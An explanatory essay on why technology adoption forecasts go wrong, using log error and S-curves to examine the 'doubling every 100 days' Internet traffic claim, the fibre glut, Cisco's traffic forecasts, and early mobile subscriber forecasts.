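# Why industry insiders underestimate the exponential adoption of new technologies, and when they do not

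## Compound growth, and how a forecast's error is measured

Companies that build or run a new technology have to forecast how quickly people will adopt it, because networks and data centres take years to plan and pay for. Some of these forecasts have been far too low. In about 1991 Motorola, which made mobile phones and network equipment, expected 100 million cellular subscribers worldwide by 2000. *Mobile on the eve of 3G* (2001) puts the number at the end of that year at more than 725 million. It was published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that compiles the world's telephone and Internet statistics. It is puzzling that a company that could see its own orders was wrong by a factor of seven.

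Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, collected Motorola's forecast and several others from the trade press and concluded that equipment suppliers, network operators and consultancies had "consistently underestimated" mobile phones for a decade. An insider is a person or body that builds, sells or runs a technology. Examples are a supplier such as Motorola, an operator (a company that runs the network or service) and an AI laboratory. Consultancies are outsiders, and so is ITU, where Kelly headed the analysis of operations and which made forecasts of its own. Since both insiders and outsiders underestimated mobile phones, we cannot conclude from these forecasts that being an insider caused the error.

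### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Something that stands at 10 and grows 60% a year reaches 16 after one year, 26 after two and 41 after three, so the yearly additions keep getting bigger although the rate never changes. (People tend to judge such growth as slower than it is.)

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would take the first value to the last. It is calculated by dividing the last value by the first, taking the root for the number of years, and subtracting one. ITU (2000) counted 11 million mobile subscribers in 1990 and 472 million in 1999. The ratio is 42.9 and its ninth root is 1.52, so the rate is 52% a year. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate and ln the natural logarithm. At 52% a year, it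 is 20 months. The constant rate smooths out differences between years. In this series, growth in single years ranged from 44% to 65%.

No market can double forever, if only because it runs out of customers. The usual picture of what happens instead is the S-curve, nearly exponential at first, then slower, then flat. Its standard formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + A e^(-rt))

N(t) is the number of users, or of whatever else is growing, at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The constant r is the growth rate at the very start, when N is far below K, and e is about 2.718. A sets the starting point, because at t = 0 the formula reduces to K / (1 + A). A technology with 10 users and a ceiling of 1,000 therefore has A = 99. The growth rate at any later time is r(1 − N/K). It falls to half of r when N reaches half the ceiling, which is also when yearly additions are largest.

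Suppose growth starts at 60% a year (r = 0.47) from a base of 10. After two years, the curve reaches 25.2 if the ceiling is 1,000 and 25.6 if it is 10,000. That difference would be lost in the error of any real count, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. After ten years, the two curves reach 526 and 991.

On a single S-curve, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but in real adoption it can also rise again. Kelly found that mobile growth had slowed and then picked up again from early 1993 in virtually every country. The reasons varied from place to place: digital networks, new licences, lower prices, and phones aimed at households instead of travelling professionals. One interpretation is that the curve's ceiling rose.

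### What people forecast

"Growth" can refer to at least five things: the number of users, how much each of them uses the technology, how much they spend on it, what it can do, and its wider effects, such as those on jobs, output or electricity demand. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

The number of mobile phone users grew much faster than spending on mobile service in the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1999, subscribers increased 43-fold, while operators' mobile revenue, in ITU's figures, rose about 17-fold, from $11 billion to $192 billion. Annual revenue per subscriber fell from roughly $1,000 to roughly $400. A forecaster who predicted the number of subscribers correctly but assumed they would keep paying 1990 prices would have forecast well over twice the actual revenue.

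A typical user in a rich country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a poor country, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). Total traffic therefore depends on where new users live as well as on how many there are.

A technology's capability is a poor guide to how widely people will adopt it. Telepoint, a cordless phone standard of the early 1990s, did well in Hong Kong and Singapore but failed in the United Kingdom with the same technology. Kelly advised forecasters to look at what consumers want before what a technology can offer.

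### Log error

Most companies measure forecast error as a percentage, dividing the size of the miss by the outcome. This works badly for a quantity that grows by multiplying. Morley, Brito and Welling give a simple example in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*. A forecast of 1,000 when the outcome is 500 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 500 when the outcome is 1,000 has an error of 50%, although both are off by a factor of two. If the quantity cannot go below zero, the error of a forecast that is too low can never exceed 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. The measure therefore barely distinguishes between large underestimates, since a forecast five times too low has an error of 80% and one a hundred times too low has an error of 99%.

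Log error, the base-2 logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast, avoids this. A value of +1 means the outcome was double the forecast, −1 that it was half, and 0 that the forecast was right. The forecast that was five times too low has a log error of +2.3, the one that was a hundred times too low +6.6, and Motorola's 100 million +2.9. (Statisticians often put the forecast on top of the fraction, which only flips the sign.) When quantities multiply, their log errors add. If a service gets twice the expected number of users (+1) and each uses it half as much as expected (−1), the errors cancel and the forecast of total use is exactly right.

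The choice of error measure can itself push forecasts down. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) cites surveys in which average percentage error is the most widely used measure of accuracy in business, and shows that choosing a forecasting method by this measure systematically favors methods that forecast too low. Suppose demand will be either 50 or 200, with equal chances. A forecast of 100, which is twice the low outcome and half the high one, has an average percentage error of 75%. A forecast of 50 has an average error of 37.5%, the lowest possible. A planner in this situation whose bonus depends on percentage error should therefore always forecast the worst case. The pull toward low forecasts grows with the spread of possible outcomes, which is widest for young technologies.

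Scoring in plain units similarly penalizes a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor. Suppose use of a technology stands at 10, and a forecaster predicts growth of 30% a year but it grows 60% a year. After five years the forecast is 37 and actual use is 105, a shortfall of 68. A forecast too high by the same factor, with growth of 97% a year, would have been 296, an overshoot of 191. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, derive the same asymmetry for epidemics, which also grow by multiplying. On the log scale the two errors are equal in size, at +1.5 and −1.5.

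The same mistake about the rate grows into a larger miss the further ahead the forecast looks:

| Years ahead | Forecast (30% a year) | Outcome (60% a year) | Outcome ÷ forecast | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 22 | 41 | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 37 | 105 | 2.8 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 138 | 1,100 | 8.0 | +3.0 |

Every year adds another 0.3 to the log error. Bosse and colleagues prove that, in general, the log error equals the error in the average continuous growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast that is eight times too low may therefore reflect no worse a judgement of growth than a one-year forecast that is 19% too low. A fair comparison gives the gap in yearly growth alongside the log error, and here that gap is 30 percentage points in both cases. The same gap matters less at very high growth rates. A forecast of 200% growth against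 an outcome of 230% is also 30 points too low, but it adds only 0.14 a year to the log error.

Log error only works for quantities above zero, so it suits users, traffic and revenue but not profits, which can be negative. Percentage error has a similar problem. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government agency, publishes long-range energy projections and later scores them. According to the notes to one of its scorecards, the average percentage error for America's net imports of natural gas shot up as those imports approached zero and then turned negative. Log error also doesn't show the absolute size of a shortfall, which matters to a company that has run out of capacity and needs a certain number of machines. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log scores alongside plain ones for much the same reason, since plain scores give most weight to the places and weeks with the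 most cases.

### Traps in scoring

The formula is the easy part. Most of the trouble lies in finding out what the forecast was and what happened.

The "actual" figure against which a forecast is judged can itself be revised. In 2024 ITU estimated that 5.5 billion people used the Internet. A year later it revised the 2024 figure to 5.8 billion and gave 6 billion for 2025, which ITU (2026) has since raised to 6.1 billion. A forecast of 5.8 billion for 2024 would have been 5% too high by the first estimate but would have matched the revised one.

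Revisions distort growth rates more, because a growth rate also depends on a starting value. In mid-2000 ITU forecast 650 million mobile subscribers for the end of that year, up 38% from its 472 million for 1999. The actual total was 725 million, a log error of +0.16. Measured from the same 472 million, growth was 54%, so the forecast looks 16 points too low. But ITU also reported that 234 million subscribers joined during 2000, which puts the 1999 total at about 491 million and growth at 48%. That reduces the gap to 10 points, so roughly a third of the miss came from undercounting subscribers in 1999.

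The starting date used to calculate a growth rate can also be wrong. Kelly listed five forecasts of subscriber numbers for 2000 and restated each as a yearly growth rate. Motorola's latest forecast, 200 million, became 24.0%, and the 350 million forecast by Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, became 36.1%. The column is headed 1995–2000, but the rates match the forecasts only if growth is calculated over six years from the 55 million subscribers at the end of 1994. From the 91 million that ITU later settled on for the end of 1995, Motorola's forecast implied growth of 17% a year and Ericsson's 31%.

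Definitions can change without notice. mobiForge's *5.3bn mobile subscribers, nearly 1bn with high speed mobile web access* reproduces ITU's count for 2010, which was 5.28 billion mobile *subscriptions*. Developed countries had 116 for every 100 inhabitants, so many people held more than one. A forecast of the number of people with mobile phones will therefore differ from a count of subscriptions even if both are perfect. Sometimes a data series ends. EIA stopped reporting the wellhead price of natural gas as of 2013, and later scorecards use the price that power plants pay.

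Mistaking the period of a growth rate can cause very large errors. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports remarks by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, who said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 "on an annualized basis". This means they would grow 80-fold if the quarter's growth continued for a full year, so they roughly tripled in the quarter (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). The title omits this qualifier and, taken literally, describes growth of about 41 million-fold a year. The period also changes the log error. Anthropic had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year, so the log error is +3 at the annual rate (80 against 10), but +0.75 over the three months that had actually passed (3.0 against 1.8).

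The tenfold figure also needs care because it may not have been a forecast. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, the company had planned for "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x", so tenfold was the top of a range. A planning figure (the capacity that a company decides to build or buy) may deliberately differ from the demand it thinks most likely. News reports can easily reduce such a range to one number and present it as a forecast.

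EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the agency's projections as "not statements of what will happen". Its central scenario, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule. Wind and solar power both outgrew the Reference case, partly because Congress kept extending their tax credits and partly because costs fell quickly. The whole gap should not be counted as forecasting error, because EIA assumed that the credits would expire but did not predict it. A better test is whether the outcome fell outside the full range of scenarios. American natural gas production did so in some years, exceeding even the case that assumed abundant supply and faster technical progress.

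## Forecasts of Internet traffic

The best-known claim about Internet growth in the 1990s was too high, whereas Motorola's forecast was too low. UUNET, a large operator of long-distance Internet lines owned by the telephone company WorldCom, claimed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 12.5-fold (2^3.65) a year, but it was roughly doubling each year. A forecaster who relied on the claim would have had a log error of −2.65 after one year and −10.6 after four years, when the forecast would have been about 1,500 times too high.

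### How fast traffic grew

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the telephone company AT&T and later at the University of Minnesota, spent years collecting evidence on Internet traffic. His paper *Internet traffic growth* estimates that traffic on US backbones (the trunk lines that join smaller networks) grew about 100% a year from 1990 to 1994, about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, and about 100% a year from 1997 to 2000. Total data traffic, most of it on lines that companies leased for their own use, grew much more slowly, by 20–30% a year in the 1980s and 30–40% a year for most of the 1990s.

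The figures up to 1994 are reliable because the US National Science Foundation paid for the main backbone and measured its traffic. The backbone carried 1.0 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in December 1990 and 16.3 terabytes in December 1994. Private operators then took over and mostly did not publish their figures. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates 1,500 terabytes for December 1996, 92 times the 1994 figure, and between 20,000 and 35,000 for December 2000. It gives no figure for 1995 and uses "doubling" to mean any growth from 70% to 150% a year. Even 150% growth is only a 2.5-fold increase a year, a fifth of what UUNET's figure implied.

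Traffic that grows 1,000% a year doubles every 106 days, so the 100-day figure was nearly right in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing turned the Internet from a tool for academics into a consumer service. But people kept using the figure after growth had slowed.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen found the first formal mention of the figure in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. An industry association's report, cited in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997.

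The US Commerce Department then brought the figure to a much larger audience in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, April 1998), its report on electronic commerce. The report stated on page 2 that traffic had been doubling every 100 days, but attributed the estimate to UUNET only on page 8, with an endnote to the Inktomi paper. Inktomi's data ended in 1996, so the rate was already more than a year out of date when the report appeared. The Associated Press credited the figure to "the government". Within a month, Curt (1998) singled it out in a newspaper column, *Internet Info for Real People*, as the one line of the report that had stuck. Dreazen later checked the documents from the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, that used the statistic and found that WorldCom was their only source.

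In 2000, people in the industry were still saying that Internet traffic doubled about every three months. Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post that September that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* describes how James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, used the rate to assure financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not catch up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Keith Mitchell, chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, said the exchange's traffic doubled about every hundred days, but its own statistics for the previous year showed a doubling time of more than 200 days.

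Simple arithmetic refuted the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko start from the roughly 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994. If that traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month, or about 5 megabits per second, around the clock, for each of 150 million American users. Most users at that time had modems that ran at no more than 28 kilobits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

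People still disagree about what UUNET's staff meant by the figure. Sources familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its fibre as traffic. WorldCom officials replied that the figure had always referred to the capacity of the company's own backbone, and that they had not meant to mislead anyone. Vint Cerf, an Internet pioneer who was then a senior vice president at WorldCom, said that traffic had never grown at anything close to 1,000% a year, which conflicts with Odlyzko's estimate for 1995 and 1996. In *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) agrees that from 1997 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another senior executive, were mostly talking about UUNET's capacity. But Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, told Odlyzko that she remembered O'Dell talking about the company's traffic. Even insiders confused traffic with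 capacity. At a conference in 1998, Bob Lucky, a telecommunications researcher, asked Sidgmore about traffic growth, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither noticed.

Even as a claim about one company's capacity, tenfold annual growth was implausible over any long period. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell described consistent tenfold growth each year, but the slides showed UUNET's domestic network growing sevenfold. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko worked backwards from the network's size in mid-1997 and calculated that, at tenfold a year, UUNET would have had only about 2,000 miles of 1.5-megabit line in mid-1994, too little to cross the United States once.

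Many insiders knew the claim was false. In August 2010 Odlyzko asked the engineers on the mailing list what they had believed during the boom. According to Odlyzko's summary, those who had joined the industry late, often at small operators, tended to take the claim seriously because their own traffic had at times grown that fast. One had seen it grow a thousandfold in two years. Engineers at large operators could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their networks, and suppliers told them what equipment was being delivered. By the late 1990s they were sure the claim was wrong. The engineers were recalling their beliefs a decade later, when the outcome was known, so fewer may have doubted the claim at the time than remember doing so.

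The engineers kept quiet for several reasons. Managers at Genuity, a smaller operator, decided that a public correction would make outsiders suspect the company was losing market share. Some engineers did not want to criticize a member of a small professional circle in front of newcomers. Others found the claim useful because managers who believed the Internet was growing explosively did not look closely at requests for more equipment.

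AT&T's Internet service, WorldNet, was telling customers that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, while AT&T's own researchers, including Odlyzko, had found that it was only doubling. The researchers had publicized this within the company, but WorldNet's managers had not heard about it. Odlyzko convinced them at a meeting at the end of 2000, and was surprised that many seemed disappointed. WorldNet's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling annually, not shrinking as the tenfold figure implied. But the claim that it was losing market share had helped WorldNet get money from AT&T.

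Better figures were available. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in early 1998 that growth had fallen back to about 100% a year, and consultancies such as Ovum and Probe Research also published estimates close to that rate. But operators would not release the data that could have settled the matter. CAIDA, a group that measures the Internet, says in its slide *so what happened instead* that true growth figures took five years to emerge, and even then they came indirectly, from sales of hardware and bandwidth.

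### The fibre glut

Odlyzko calculates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 American companies increased the total length of long-distance fibre about fivefold. In the same period, engineers learned to send many more colours of light down each strand, which raised the capacity of a fibre about a hundredfold. Together these changes multiplied total capacity by about 500, while demand grew about fourfold.

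Odlyzko attributes this to two mistakes. Companies assumed an astronomical growth rate for Internet traffic, and they then applied that rate to the whole long-distance network, although the Internet was only a tenth of it. The fourfold growth in demand follows from Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997:

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
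|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other data services | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Whole network | 100% | | 399 |

The two mistakes differ greatly in size. Applying the correct Internet growth rate, 100% a year, to the whole network gives sixteenfold growth in four years, which is four times too high. Using the Internet's true starting share of 10% but assuming that it doubles every 100 days gives growth of about 2,500-fold. Anyone who believed that would have expected even a 500-fold increase in capacity to run out before the middle of 2001. Making both mistakes gives a forecast of about 25,000-fold growth.

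The 500-fold figure exaggerates how much money companies wasted, because it counts what the fibre could carry with every strand and every channel in use. Digging the trench costs far more than the glass, so it makes sense to lay cables of up to 432 strands, leave most of them dark, and add the expensive electronics in stages. According to Laser Focus World, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only about 10% of fibres carried traffic, and that operators had switched on only about 10% of the channels in those. A better guide to the excess is an analyst's estimate that Internet traffic used 5–15% of the backbone capacity that operators had fully equipped. Some of the remainder was a sensible reserve, since peak traffic can be three or four times the norm and networks need spare lines for breakdowns.

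Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. Dreazen reports that most of the long-distance data companies filed for bankruptcy. Hecht, in *OSA Centennial Snapshots*, puts the losses from the fibre boom in the trillion-dollar range.

Global Crossing, one of the bankrupt companies, had correctly forecast the growth of demand. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023) reports that the company's business plan for a transatlantic cable assumed demand would double every year, which Odlyzko learned while consulting on lawsuits after the crash. Global Crossing also wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get the fibre, ships and permits to lay their own cables. Competition from companies that believed in tenfold growth contributed to its failure, as did its expansion into networks on land.

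Some of the boom's promoters also argued, without relying on any growth rate, that extra capacity creates its own demand. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however big it is. Coffman and Odlyzko tested the idea on the British academic network JANET, which doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998. A press release a few days later said that afternoon usage was already above 80 of the new 90 megabits per second, but the network's daily statistics show that traffic on the link rose by less than a third.

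### Forecasts that were too low

Coffman and Odlyzko write that the telecommunications industry repeatedly underestimated demand for bandwidth in the 1990s. Data was long a tiny share of network traffic, so even rapid growth in data barely affected the total. If data is 1% of traffic and doubles in a year while voice grows 10%, total traffic grows 11%. Planners had also seen earlier expectations of rapid growth fail. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, but growth then slowed to 25–30%. In the early 1990s, companies lost a lot of money on plans to bring 500 television channels into every home.

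The rapid growth of Internet traffic in 1995 and 1996 surprised operators. One engineer told Odlyzko that before then, engineers at a large operator routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts. At the peak of the boom, according to the engineer, the marketers were telling the engineers to plan for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm this account when he reported it.

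Extrapolating recent growth would have produced both errors. A planner at the end of 1994 who assumed that traffic would keep doubling every year would have forecast 65 terabytes for December 1996. The actual figure was 1,500, a log error of +4.5, or +2.3 per year. A planner at the end of 1996 who extrapolated the 92-fold growth of the previous two years would have forecast about 12.7 million terabytes for December 2000. The actual figure was 20,000–35,000, an error of between −2.1 and −2.3 per year. Both planners would have had accurate data on recent growth, but their forecasts would have failed because the growth rate changed.

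Coffman and Odlyzko measured current growth correctly, but their own outlook suffered from a milder version of this problem and was probably far too high for later in the decade. In 2001 they saw "reasonable arguments" that traffic would keep doubling every year until the end of the decade. Optics & Photonics News' *Too Much Fiber?* reports that many analysts expected the same and therefore denied that there was a glut. But US growth had already slowed to 85% in 2002, according to an analyst quoted by Laser Focus World, and Cerf expected as little as 40% for 2003. Cisco (2018), the network equipment maker, later put average worldwide growth since 2005 at 36% a year. If that average held in each year from 2005 to 2010, traffic grew less than fivefold, while yearly doubling would have multiplied it by 32. The comparison is rough because Cisco's figure is worldwide and the 2001 outlook concerned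 US backbones.

### Cisco's yearly forecasts

Cisco began its series of forecasts in 2005. As a supplier, it gains from high expectations, but in the late 2010s its forecasts of total traffic were slightly too low. Each edition contains an estimate for the latest full year and a forecast for five years later. The table shows figures from Cisco (2016), Cisco (2017) and Cisco (2018), in exabytes (billions of gigabytes) a month. The last two columns assume that traffic grows at a constant rate between the two published figures.

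| Edition | Latest estimate | Five-year forecast | Growth per year | Implied for 2017 | Implied for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 72.5 (2015) | 194 (2020) | 22% | 108 | 194 |
| 2017 | 96 (2016) | 278 (2021) | 24% | 119 | 225 |
| 2018 | 122 (2017) | 396 (2022) | 27% | 122 (estimate) | 247 |

The 2016 edition of Cisco's forecast implied traffic of 88 exabytes a month for 2016, and Cisco later reported 96, a log error of +0.12. For 2017 it implied 108 against a reported 122 (+0.18). The 2017 edition had an error of only +0.04 for 2017. These errors are much smaller than UUNET's, but all are underestimates, and Cisco raised its forecast for 2020 by more than a quarter over two editions. Its forecasters expected growth to slow, as it does on an S-curve, but growth slowed less than they had assumed, from 32% in 2016 to 27% in 2017 rather than to 22%. The reported figures are also Cisco's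 own estimates, built partly from analysts' forecasts, so they are not an independent check on its accuracy.

Traffic exceeded the forecast even though Cisco had expected too many devices. The 2016 edition implied 19.7 billion connected devices in 2017, but Cisco later counted 18 billion (−0.13). Traffic per device was therefore about 6.8 gigabytes a month, against an implied 5.5 (+0.31). Faster connections probably explain part of the difference, since average fixed broadband speed reached 39 megabits per second in 2017, against an implied 32.

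The three editions contain estimates of actual traffic only up to 2017, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were. Checking those forecasts against another organisation's figures requires matching definitions. Cisco's totals cover all traffic that uses the Internet's technical standards, including traffic on private networks. The 2017 edition's forecast for 2021 works out at an average of about 236 exabytes a month on the public Internet, out of a total of 278. Even a perfect forecast of the total would therefore be about 18% higher than a count of public Internet traffic alone.

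Cisco's forecast of the number of Internet users is easier to check. The 2018 edition predicted 4.8 billion users in 2022. ITU's revised count for 2024 is 5.8 billion, so Cisco was right only if the number of users grew 10% a year from 2022 to 2024. ITU's figures show growth of only 3–5% from 2024 to 2025. Unless growth was unusually fast in 2023 and 2024, the world had more than 5 billion users in 2022, and Cisco's forecast was too low.

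## Forecasts of mobile phones and mobile data

Mobile phone forecasts are easier to check than Internet traffic forecasts because mobile operators published their subscriber numbers, while most Internet operators did not publish their traffic figures. The best-known mobile forecast, that the American market would reach 900,000 subscribers by 2000, is one of the worst documented.

### The forecast of 900,000

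The usual story is that in about 1980, before Americans could subscribe to a commercial cellular service, a study for AT&T forecast 900,000 US subscribers by 2000. The country had about 109 million at the end of that year, roughly 120 times as many (a log error of +6.9). AT&T was an industry insider that ran most of the American telephone network, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented cellular technology.

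Accounts differ about who made the forecast. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits the consultancy McKinsey, which AT&T had hired. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, credit Bell Labs. According to a company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, found the number in 1981 among projections AT&T had filed with the FCC. The newsletter *So What?* turns McKinsey's 900,000 into a forecast for the whole world.

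Most of these accounts could be true together, since AT&T may have filed a figure that consultants or its own laboratory had worked out. The filing is the best evidence, because it ties the number to a public record and dates it to 1981 or earlier. McKinsey's role is the least certain part. The worldwide version is probably a mistake, since the other three accounts all describe an American forecast. But even Sheth and Sisodia were writing more than ten years after the forecast, when the industry knew how wrong it had been.

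A better-documented forecast was hardly more accurate. In early 1984, when fewer than 50,000 Americans had signed up, Donald Porter, director of marketing at the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008), a trade paper's look back at the industry, recalls that the claim seemed boastful. The forecast's log error is +5.8. It implied growth of about 24% a year for 17 years, but the market grew about 57% a year. So even without the 900,000 story, there is good evidence that American insiders were wrong by a factor of 50.

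Demand started to exceed the forecasts almost immediately. In Chicago, where the first American service opened in October 1983, the forecast for the first year was 7,000 to 10,000 customers. According to Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, 4,000 to 5,000 had placed orders within a week. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that many early estimates put the United States below 1 million subscribers in 1990. The country passed 1 million in 1987, exceeding AT&T's forecast for 2000 thirteen years early. In Australia, the state operator, Telecom, launched its service in 1987 and expected 200,000 users within a decade. Corner (2013), a journalist who covered the launch, recalls that it reached 250,000 in 1991.

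People usually cite the forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers to explain a blunder by AT&T. When the government broke up the company in 1984, AT&T let its cellular licences go to the new regional telephone companies, and about a decade later it paid some $12 billion for McCaw's cellular business to get back into the market. But McCaw had seen the same low forecast and applied for licences. The difference in the companies' size probably explains part of why they acted differently. Sheth and Sisodia put the average American bill in 1985 at $197 a month, and at that price 900,000 subscribers would have paid about $2.1 billion a year. That would have been a sideline for AT&T, while McCaw's cable company had revenue of $5 million a year.

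The forecast was also much less wrong about revenue than about subscriber numbers. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, published in 2000, put the annual revenue of American wireless carriers at $44 billion. That is about 21 times the $2.1 billion that 900,000 subscribers would have paid at 1985 prices, a log error of +4.4, compared with +6.9 for subscribers. The difference of 2.5 comes from revenue per subscriber falling to about a sixth of its 1985 level. Someone at AT&T who thought that only people willing to pay nearly $200 a month would ever subscribe was misjudging prices as much as demand.

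### Subscriber forecasts in the 1990s

By the early 1990s forecasters had nearly ten years of data, but their forecasts were still far too low. Kelly's table of 1991–92 forecasts from the trade press includes several besides Motorola's. The consultancy BIS Strategic Decisions expected 1.9 million Europeans to subscribe to GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995. More than 7 million had subscribed by the middle of that year. Three other organisations forecast that Europe would have 11.5 million, 16 million and 20 million cellular subscribers in 2000, but it had already passed 19 million by mid-1995. A firm called Economic Services expected the market to grow 15% a year, which would be 1.7-fold growth over four years. From 1991 to 1995 it grew 48.8% a year worldwide, or 4.9-fold in total.

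American analysts did no better. In late 1993 the industry celebrated its tenth birthday with jokes about its early forecasts, and RCR Wireless notes that its new forecasts were just as far off. They predicted that the United States would reach 25 million subscribers by 1997, but the FCC said in 1995 that the country had already passed that number.

Kelly's second table lists forecasts from 1995, when forecasters knew that the previous round had failed. Motorola had doubled its worldwide forecast for 2000 from 100 million to 200 million. The consultancy MTA-EMCI expected 246 million, the ITU itself 260 million, AT&T 300 million and Ericsson 350 million. The actual figure was more than 725 million, more than double even Ericsson's forecast.

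All five forecasters expected growth to slow sharply, but it didn't. The number of subscribers grew by an average of 51% a year from the end of 1995, when there were 91 million by ITU's later count, to the end of 2000. This was slightly faster than in the previous four years. Someone who had read Kelly's paper in March 1996, taken its estimate of just under 80 million subscribers and continued the recent 48.8% growth for five more years would have forecast about 580 million, a log error of +0.3 compared with +1.1 for Ericsson. Extrapolating recent growth would therefore have beaten every insider on the list for mobile phones in 1996, although it had failed badly for Internet traffic in both 1994 and 1996.

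The forecasters had reason to expect a slowdown, because American growth had just fallen to 32% in 1992. It rebounded to 46% in 1993. Kelly calls this dip and recovery the "double peak" and considers it one of the main reasons forecasts only two years old were "hopelessly out of date" by 1996. A slowing growth rate looks like the upper half of an S-curve, so anyone who fitted an S-curve to data from 1992 would have put the ceiling much too low.

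Part of the rebound came from Japan, where the government deregulated the handset market in April 1994 and new operators entered in 1995. The existing operators cut their prices, and subscribers rose from 4.3 million to 8 million in a year. The Philippines had five operators competing on price, and its subscribers more than doubled in 1995, from 202,000 to 484,000. In Hong Kong, growth picked up when the full networks got more capacity. In Italy and Germany, the market grew rapidly only after operators replaced domestic standards with ones also used in other countries, which made phones cheaper to manufacture. Most of these changes were decisions by governments and operators, which a forecaster could not have predicted from past subscriber numbers.

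Lower prices also brought in more personal users. Sheth and Sisodia report that business users bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in the United States in 1988 and personal users bought 25%. By 1994 personal users were 46.7% of customers, slightly more than business users. The average monthly bill had fallen from $197 to about $70, and a phone that had cost about $3,000 in 1983 was often free with a contract. A forecaster who correctly estimated how many travelling executives would want a car phone might still have missed most of the market.

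Forecasters also had difficulty judging whether mobile phones would replace fixed ones. Kelly looked at the Nordic countries, then the most advanced market. Between 1988 and 1992, new fixed lines fell from 378,000 to 125,000 a year, while new mobile subscribers rose from 161,000 to 249,000. These figures suggested that the two were dividing up a set number of customers, but a forecast based on that assumption would have been badly wrong by 1994. After 1992, new mobile subscribers doubled in successive years, and new fixed lines increased as well.

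Kelly thought the forecasters' caution was understandable but their margin of error was too great. The low forecasts left the industry short of network capacity, radio spectrum, handsets and SIM cards. But operators easily met the targets in their business plans, so they had little reason to be angry with the forecasters.

### Mobile services that forecasters overrated

In the same decade, forecasters in the same industry were far too optimistic about cordless phones. Telepoint, which used the CT-2 standard, let people make calls from a cheap handset near a public base station. DECT was a later digital standard for cordless phones. Keith Mallinson, an industry analyst who reviewed several old forecasts in RCR Wireless' *Stellar data traffic growth forecast to persist with 5G and FWA*, says that plenty of the forecasters criticised for underestimating cellular "overshot by orders of magnitude"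 on DECT and CT-2.

Mallinson gives no figures, so these forecasts can't go in a table, and the account is one analyst's recollection about 30 years later. But "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100, or a log error of −6.6, which is nearly as large as the error in the 900,000 forecast and in the opposite direction. Both errors may well have come from assuming that cellular phones would stay as expensive as they were in the 1980s. If they had, many people would have wanted a cheaper phone that only worked in some places. When cellular prices fell, there was much less reason to buy one.

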